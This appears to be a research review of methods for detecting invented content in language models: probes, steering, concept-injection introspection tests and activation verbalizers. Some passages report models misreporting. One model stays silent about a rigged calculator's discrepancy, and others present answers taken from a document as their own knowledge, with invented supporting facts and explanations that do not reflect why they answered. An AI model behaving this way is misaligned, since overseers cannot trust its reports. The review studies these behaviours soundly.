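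Errors in the labels make all these figures less certain. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled items. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The best probe caught only about 70% of the invented items in long answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If 10 of 100 items in a text were invented, it would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag nine. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B partway through doubtful answers on SimpleQA. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

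The method is weakest on errors like the one about Karpathy, where the person and the paper are both real and only the link between them is false.

A probe trained on one model's activations also worked when that model read finished text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar loss, about 0.02, when the probe does not use activations from the model that wrote the text. Much of what these probes detect is therefore also present in a model that only reads the invented answer. That model may be responding to names that are unfamiliar to it or that do not fit the context. Consistent with this, Obeso and colleagues' probes worked less well on text by larger models, which may include true facts that the reading model never learned.

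### Whether probes detect truth or recall

If probes respond to familiarity, they should miss false answers that the model associates strongly with a familiar name. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model's wrong answer draws on what it has learned about him. If the model answers that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has learned little about her that it could use.

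The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how far the next-token distribution moved, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. An error counted as associated if the distribution moved more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of 8,787 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, 1,406 (16%) were associated. The table shows how well different signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers.

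| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Counting Wikipedia page views, which requires no access to the model, detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, so much of the probes' success on these errors could come from the rarity of the name. The probes detected associated errors better than page views did, but were still unreliable.

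Part of the gap follows from the method, because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers on one internal measure. They acknowledge this for the attention results. The low scores for page views and answer probability are stronger evidence, since the definition used neither measure.

Associated errors are also more common for well-known subjects, which users are more likely to ask about. They made up about 1% of wrong answers for the least popular names and 29% for the most popular. Training the model to decline had the same weakness as the probes. When trained on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of questions that led to associated errors. It also declined about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only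 33% of new questions that led to them.

### Runs that split after the same prompt

A probe can also succeed by learning which questions tend to produce errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a task in which the correct label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. For a Qwen model, knowing the identifier was enough to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.98, without any activations. Adding activations to the other available signals raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.03 and 0.06.

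Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for topic and difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in models that pass each activation through the same layers repeatedly. Activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty, but they could still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one when both were to the same question.

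Akarlar (2026) used such pairs in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* to study when right and wrong answers diverge. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7, and counted a prompt as split if at least two completions were correct and at least two were wrong. Twenty-seven prompts split, including nearly all of those with a false premise, 8 of 22 about invented people, places or theories, and 4 of 14 about ordinary facts. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", three completions correctly named Naypyidaw, and 17 gave wrong answers such as Yangon.

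In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analyzed for timing, the next-token distributions of right and wrong runs differed clearly as soon as the software had drawn the first token. Part of this result is unavoidable because all runs of a prompt have identical activations before the first draw, and afterward one run continues from "Yangon" and another from "Naypyidaw". Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split, not its cause. The result still limits detectors, since a probe that reads only the prompt can estimate how often the model will be wrong about Myanmar's capital but cannot tell which of the 20 runs will be wrong.

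Akarlar trained such a probe, and its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the share of wrong completions across all 61 prompts. But the correlation was −0.05 within the prompts about invented things and −0.20 within those with a false premise, so the probe had mostly learned to tell one kind of prompt from another. The correlation was 0.45 within the prompts about ordinary facts, but there were only 14 of these, so this could be chance.

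Akarlar then used patching to test whether a single activation could change the outcome. Putting an activation from a wrong run into a correct one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse corrected a wrong answer in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% when the model answered again without patching. Akarlar concludes that a model easily starts inventing an answer but has difficulty recovering.

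The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. Each figure comes from only 24 trials, and the highest figures are from the best of 28 layers. Patching the same layer at the same step corrected 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of wrong answers in three parts of the study, so chance alone produces large differences. The 87.5% figure also lacks a suitable control, because Akarlar tested arbitrary activations only in wrong runs. A fresh answer to these prompts was correct only about a tenth of the time, so an arbitrary disturbance might also make most correct answers wrong.

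In the same study, a probe using one direction distinguished invented from correct answers with about 80% accuracy. But steering the model by removing that direction as it wrote did not prevent inventions, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps.

### Refusal and confabulation directions in small models

Steering works better on the decision whether to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied this decision with 784 questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined to answer 147. All the refusals were on questions about later events. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, so a probe might only detect the date.

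Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, length and year. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether Qwen would decline or give a wrong answer. The difference was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. At predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the probe was 2.4 points more accurate.

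Kazei then pushed Qwen's activation along the refusal direction once, just before the first token of the answer. The strength is a multiple of the activation's typical length, and negative values are pushes away from refusal. Each row covers 30 questions.

| Original response | Outcome after the push | −1.2 | 0 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
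| Wrong | Declines to answer | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Gives a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Stays correct | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

The push controls how the answer begins more than what it contains. Qwen's refusals usually open with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and a strong push produced such an opening almost every time, but the model still went on to give an answer in about two thirds of cases. Forcing the same opening words without changing any activation produced refusals equally often. Pushing in the opposite direction mostly turned refusals into invented answers, so the refusals had not been replacing correct ones. Pushing in random directions had little effect on Qwen at strengths up to the activation's own length, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the results at +0.9.

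Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marks confabulation and found none. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. The dictionary captures only about half of the variation in these activations, so a marker could exist outside it. To explain the result, Kazei proposes that Qwen answers by default and declines only when given a cue, such as a recent date, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. If so, an invented answer in Qwen would have no special signal, because the same default would produce both invented and correct answers.

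Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, a probe outperformed features of the question by 24.9 points at predicting whether the model's answers were correct, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen. Most of this lead remained when Kazei left out the refusals. The probe may still be detecting how familiar the subject is, as Cheang and colleagues' results suggest.

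These models are similar in size and overall accuracy but differ in their default response and in how much can be read from their activations. Extending results from any one of them to a much larger chatbot is therefore risky. Kazei suspects that post-training is the main cause of the differences. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. Size is probably not the main cause, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Testing the post-training explanation would require training the same model with and without the step Meta used.

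## What invented content shows about a model's defaults and internal state

A probe reads a model's activations directly, but most users see only the text. They might hope that an invented answer reveals something about the state that produced it. It does so only if its content changes when that state changes, by more than the model's ordinary habits would explain. A likelihood ratio expresses this. The evidence that content x gives for state s over state t, in bits, is

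evidence = log₂ (P(x | s) / P(x | t))

Suppose researchers can put a model into a "bread" state or a "volcano" state and then ask what is on its mind. If it answers "apple" 60% of the time in both states, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer gives no evidence about which state it is in. If it answers "bread" 10% of the time in the bread state and 0.1% of the time in the volcano state, that answer provides 6.6 bits of evidence for the bread state, although the model seldom gives it. If the model never names anything when its activations are unmodified, any name, including "apple", suggests that someone has changed them. The same test applies to verbalizers, language models that describe another model's activations in words.

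### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Concept injection uses steering to run this test. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried it on Anthropic's Claude models:

1. The researcher records the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words.
2. A prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so in half of the trials. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
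3. In the injection trials, the software adds the "bread" direction to the activations, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

A trial counted as a success if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

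Much of the surrounding text has no such support. In one trial, Opus 4.1 correctly connected the injection with shouting but also called it "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments, because the experiment can check only the detection and the concept. Random directions were harder to detect, and Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength. The words it named, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern and can't be checked, because nobody knows what a random direction means.

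### Two large open models and 821 concepts

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added 771 concepts to Lindsey's 50 and varied the layer and strength of the injection, which gave 61,575 trials for Qwen and 26,272 for Llama. Another language model graded the responses, and the rates below exclude those that were garbled or off-topic.

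| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a thought, best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Names the concept, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False reports without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen's two peaks come from different layers, so their ratio does not give the share of its reports that were correct. Llama's peaks are both at layer 30, where it named the right concept or a related one in about two in five of its reports.

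An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 unrelated questions, such as whether most spiders have six legs. Injections hardly changed most of the answers, although Qwen began to claim a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time. Questions that imitated the experiment more closely produced more false claims. The researchers told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it could feel them. At layer 30 and the highest injection strength, it said yes 29% of the time. Asked in similar wording whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16% of the time. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these false claims, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result at that layer.

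At many other layers, it could explain nearly all of it. While the researchers injected a concept into Qwen, they showed it a transcript of the experiment with a different model and asked whether that model had received a thought. Qwen said yes about as often as it did for itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that layers with a large gap between these two rates showed direct access to the model's own state. They lost confidence in this argument when a longer prompt about Qwen itself made it say yes less often, at a rate similar to that for the other model. This suggested that prompt length had caused much of the gap.

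Small models' reports of injected concepts may reflect only a tendency to say yes. The 2026 paper *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested 40 combinations of layer and injection strength and found that a general shift toward "yes" explained the whole increase in reported injections. A question with ten possible answers avoids this problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in the prompt and asked the model which one. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters all beat the 10% expected from guessing.

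### How often Qwen would say "apple" anyway

Qwen made 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, and 3,542 of them were "apple". "Apple" was not among the 821 concepts, so it was never exactly right. "Dog" came second, at 6%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They argue that a model with partial access to the concept would make wrong guesses related to it. Their grading weakens this argument. They told the grader to accept related concepts, such as "cold" for "snow", and to mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated, so wrong guesses were unrelated by definition. The low rate of correct guesses is better evidence for their conclusion,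 because it already counts near misses as correct.

Whether "apple" is a surprising guess depends on the reference distribution, as detection scores do. The last column of the table is log₂(74.8% / baseline probability).

| Baseline | Probability of "apple" | Excess among wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word counts | 0.003% | 14.6 bits |
| The experiment's prompt, no injection | at most 0.014% | at least 12.4 bits |
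| "Pick a random word" | 2.4% | 5.0 bits |
| "Say a word" | 21.3% | 1.8 bits |
| "Name a noun, any noun" | 35.2% | 1.1 bits |
| "Name a word" | 96.9% | −0.4 bits |

Qwen gives "apple" far more often than the word appears in ordinary text, but slightly less often than its answers to "Name a word" would predict. Ordinary word counts are a poor baseline because they measure how often people use words in sentences, while Qwen had to pick a single word with little to guide it.

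Given the experiment's own prompt without an injection, Qwen assigned "apple" almost no probability at any layer. But in that case it answers that it detects nothing, so the low probability is little evidence of which word it would name if it had to. A fairer baseline would start an unmodified model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and measure the probabilities of the next word. Lindsey observed something close to this in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. It sometimes reported thoughts when there had been no injection, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant".

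Llama's guesses are harder to explain. It gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word, yet "apple" made up 21.3% of its wrong guesses, an excess of 11 bits. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering itself may favor the word. If so, guessing "apple" would be evidence that someone had disturbed Llama's activations, but not of which concept they had added.

### Separating the report from the name

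Lederman and Mahowald then tested whether they could change how often the models named the concept without changing how often the models reported a thought. In the standard prompt, the model's first reply is "Ok." They replaced it with the injected concept, for example "Bread." Naming improved more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 points (from 6.1% to 23.8%, at layer 35), and its largest gain in detection was 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1%, at layer 75). Without an injection, the replacement word caused no false reports.

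A hint in the prompt would help anyone guess, so the gain in naming is unsurprising. It shows that a correct name can come partly from the prompt, which makes such a name weaker evidence about the activations. But detection rose too, so the experiment does not fully separate the influence of the prompt from that of the activations.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90, which suggests that continued steering had been pushing the word into the answer. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. The evidence that naming depends on continued steering is therefore weakest at these earlier layers, several of which had produced the most credible reports,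 judging by the controls.

The timing of the guesses fits the researchers' account better. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer on average, compared with about 15 words for correct guesses when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. Qwen seems to give its default word early unless steering is strong enough to displace it.

### Evidence that the concept gets through

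Other experiments found that Qwen models can carry more information about the injected concept than Qwen's guesses of "apple" suggest. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the steering and asked it to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, in shuffled order. They read the probabilities of the nine numbers from a layer near the end of the network instead of waiting for an answer.

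With the best of 24 prompts, these probabilities correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the injected concept and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". On average, the choice gave 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). With a prompt that accurately described the injection, it gave 0.61 bits, or 1.05 if the prompt also included a text arguing that models can introspect.

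The model's choice passes the dependence test, because it changes when the injected concept changes. Lederman and Mahowald object that this result shows only that the effects of steering persist, and that the model may not recognize them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The objection matters for claims about introspection, but it matters less to a researcher who only wants to know what is in the activations, since a persistent trace is informative whether or not the model recognizes it.

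*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a mechanism that resembles the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Gate" features push the model toward answering no. An injection activates many weaker features, which suppress the gates and allow a yes. Resetting the most important gates to their normal values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, in trials where the researchers started the model's answer with a claim of detection.

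These results support the view that detection and naming use mostly separate mechanisms. They also show that detection depends partly on the injected concept. Some of the features that suppress the gates respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is "granite", and the detection rate ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments". If researchers had injected one of those two concepts, a "yes" alone would be strong evidence that it was "trees".

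Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and, at every injection strength except the highest, in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one. At those strengths, a report therefore gave almost no evidence of an injection (between −0.1 and 0 bits).

Steering alone can make a model mention a concept, so a correct name may not be a response to the question about thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models that process images and text, using the same injection with two prompts while the model was shown a gray image. When asked about injected thoughts, Gemma 3 27B reported one and gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials. When asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the injected word in only 3.3%. There were three false reports in 972 trials without an injection.

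The tenfold difference is the strongest sign that Gemma's correct names go beyond ordinary steering. It could still have a simpler cause if "the first word that comes to mind" has a strong default answer that hides the injected concept. The result also may not generalize, because the four other models that followed both prompts all named the concept less often when asked about thoughts.

### Reports that depend on something else

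An invented report can vary with a real state but describe it wrongly. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although the researchers had injected nothing. It named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. These reports were false, but they were good evidence of what Gemma was looking at.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, produced a similar confusion with text, without changing the activations. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. When the only choices were an injected thought or no manipulation, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often labeled these trials as injections. When the researchers added manipulation through the prompt as a third choice, Llama still chose injection disproportionately often,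 and Qwen mostly chose no manipulation.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a sensitivity to anything unusual. An injection was the only unusual event in Lindsey's experiment, so the two explanations predicted the same answers. A report can therefore pass the dependence test when the comparison is with an undisturbed model but fail it when the comparison is with a model disturbed in some other way.

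### Wrong answers of the right kind

Part of an invented answer can depend on the question even when it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Stochastic Chameleons* that errors caused by irrelevant text in the prompt follow abstract categories. The model predicts a class of answer and then a member of that class, while competing circuits determine which features of the prompt it uses.

Suppose a prompt mentions a sushi restaurant and then asks for the native language of an obscure painter, and the model answers "Japanese". Asking for the painter's profession instead would change the kind of answer. Removing the restaurant might change the language, while substituting another obscure painter might change nothing. In that case, the answer would be evidence of how the model interpreted the question and which words influenced it, but not of anything it had learned about the painter.

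Some wrong answers carry more information than others. A model that gives Yangon as the capital of Myanmar has named the country's largest city and former capital, and it would name a different city for a different country. A steered Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes said that Michael Batkin plays chess, an answer that names a sport but contains no information about Batkin.

Cheng and colleagues worked in a controlled setting, so they could vary the prompt and see which part of the answer changed. A user can run a rough version of this test by deleting a suspicious sentence from the prompt, or changing a name in it, and asking again.

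### Facts invented to support an answer

Models also invent facts to justify an answer they have taken from the prompt. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 factual questions, each with a document containing a plausible false answer. The models adopted the false answer in 2,263 responses. Software then searched these responses for cases where the model presented that answer as its own knowledge, and flagged 15.2% of those from Llama 4 Maverick and 3.6% to 6.2% of those from the other models. A manual check found that about 40% of the flags were mistaken, which would put Llama's rate near 9%.

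Those rates may understate the problem, because about 70% of the 2,263 responses came from trials with instructions to use only the document, which gave the model little reason to claim knowledge of its own.

When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama answered a question about the city's location by inventing a village called The Hague in Nebraska. When a document described "Load" as a platform game, Llama insisted that such a video game existed. These details probably depend on the document. If it had placed The Hague in Ohio, Llama might have invented a village there, but the study cannot confirm this because each question had only one false answer. The inventions are evidence that the answer came from the document, not that Llama had learned of any such village.

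The reasoning that models wrote before answering changed little when their answer changed. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that attributed claims to the document or to the model's own knowledge, then compared the embeddings of the two reasoning texts. Their average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, and it contributed only 12 pairs.

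Embeddings can miss a small but decisive change, such as an added "not". The same problem can occur without embeddings. In two responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three facts about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, but it accepted the document's claim that Seki was a politician in one and rejected it in the other. A reader who saw only those facts could not have predicted the decision.

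On obscure subjects, models that had answered correctly before seeing the document gave slightly higher confidence ratings than models that had not. The correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

A successful result does not validate the model's explanation for it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler, which translates program code into instructions for a processor. Their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations matched the measurements. The gap reversed when the language models tuned the training settings of machine-learning models, where their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices worked. The explanations were coherent in both cases. The total swing was 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to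 91, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

People invent reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with general theories about what causes such behavior, instead of observing their own thinking. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only heard a situation described gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. The outsiders' explanations are the baseline that the dependence test needs. A researcher could get a similar baseline for models by giving a second model the question and the first model's answer, and asking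 why someone might have answered that way. If the two models' explanations match, the first model's explanation is not evidence that it has special access to its own reasons.

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with this account because Qwen seems to detect a real anomaly and then make up its content. The comparison fits Llama's village in Nebraska better than Qwen's "apple". The shoppers gave plausible reasons for their choices, and Llama invented a place that suited the document. "Apple" does not make the report of an injected thought any more plausible, and may simply be the word Qwen produces when it has to name something.

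## Invented claims in tools that translate activations into text

A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the description can include things that no researcher thought to test for. But the verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can invent a claim about an activation much as a chatbot can invent a citation.

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The target model, the one under study, processes a text, and the software records its activation at one layer and position.
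2. The software inserts this activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a placeholder token.
3. The verbalizer continues the prompt, one token at a time.

Some verbalizers are unmodified copies of the target model, while others have extra training. An activation oracle, for example, is trained on questions about activations where the answers are known. It can then answer a researcher's questions about new activations, such as which language the text that produced them is in.

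The third step is ordinary text generation, so information from the verbalizer's own training can enter the description. Suppose the target model has learned that a certain Yuki comes from Peru. The verbalizer may recover the name from the activation but answer "Japan" because it associates the name with that country. The answer would be fluent and specific, but it would reflect the verbalizer's training instead of the target's.

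### Whose knowledge a description contains

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a common test of verbalizers requires activations. In this test, the target model is given a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The researchers compared two verbalizers with a copy of the same model that was given the text and the question but no activation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only copy and a trained verbalizer were both right 64% of the time, while Patchscopes, an untrained verbalizer, was right 38% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy did better than both verbalizers. A verbalizer can therefore pass this test by working out what the text said and answering from its own knowledge.

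To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favorite food. They trained the target model on biographies of these people but did not show the biographies to the verbalizer. In one version, the attributes fit the person's name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words. The table shows how often each method named the right country with Llama 3.1 8B.

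| Facts the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer did well only when a person's name was a clue to the answer. When it read activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, even though the original facts were not in that model's training data.

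The researchers then reversed the situation by training the verbalizer on fantasy people. Averaged over the six attributes, the verbalizer was right 24% of the time when the target had also learned about such people and 27% when it had not. For Patchscopes, the figures were 35% and 37%. If the descriptions had drawn only on what the target had learned, accuracy should have fallen to zero when the target had learned nothing about these people. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some right answers were luck. Still, the descriptions fail the dependence test, because changing what the target had learned made no visible difference to accuracy.

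The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of invention. A model may retrieve someone's favorite food only when it is needed, so the activation may not contain it. In a later version of the task, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 25% accuracy, so the facts may have been hard for any method to recover. But a verbalizer that can't recover a fact should give no answer, and these verbalizers gave a country.

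### Training a description to rebuild the activation

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together, both of which start as copies of the target. A verbalizer, AV, writes a description z of an activation h. A reconstructor, AR, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

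L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

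The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write summaries imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Training on these summaries brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that reduced the reconstruction error, with the usual KL penalty. The finished autoencoders, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

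Like the pretraining loss, this loss has no term for truth. If a text is about Korean history, falsely claiming that it names a certain Korean king may still help the reconstructor, because a text about that king would produce a similar activation. The loss also does not require readable text. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

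The descriptions might also carry a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

An activation oracle answers a specific question, and the wording can suggest an answer. The autoencoder's verbalizer avoids this source of invention because it gets the same general request every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why an assistant had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason about making a brand name memorable.

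### Which claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme held up much more often than specific ones. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, give the rates:

| Claim about | Example | Accurate |
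|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific historical source that the text never mentioned. Such a claim can be good evidence of the text's subject but not of the specific detail it gives.

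The researchers also looked for ways to identify true claims. They ran the verbalizer at each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often each claim from the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Like repeated sampling, this check misses false claims that the verbalizer makes consistently. Neighboring activations also come from nearly the same text, so ten descriptions provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

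In another test, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and gave the reconstructor the remaining text. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences appeared on average but were noisy for individual texts, so the test cannot establish whether any one claim is true.

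The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the descriptions became more informative, although one would expect the rate to fall because true claims earn more reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably does not reward invention directly. They advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur.

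### How descriptions led to faulty training data

A description with wrong details can still identify the right cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne".

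The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five such conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the eventual language appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that tended to mention Russian regardless of the conversation would have done so in all five.

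The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These are much stronger evidence than the descriptions, but the descriptions indicated what to look for. An activation oracle could have helped only if someone had thought to ask it about the user's native language.

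In a second case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

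### Editing a description to change behavior

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can edit a description and use the difference as a steering direction:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The tool's description of the activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, and used the edited version to steer the model at that one token. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

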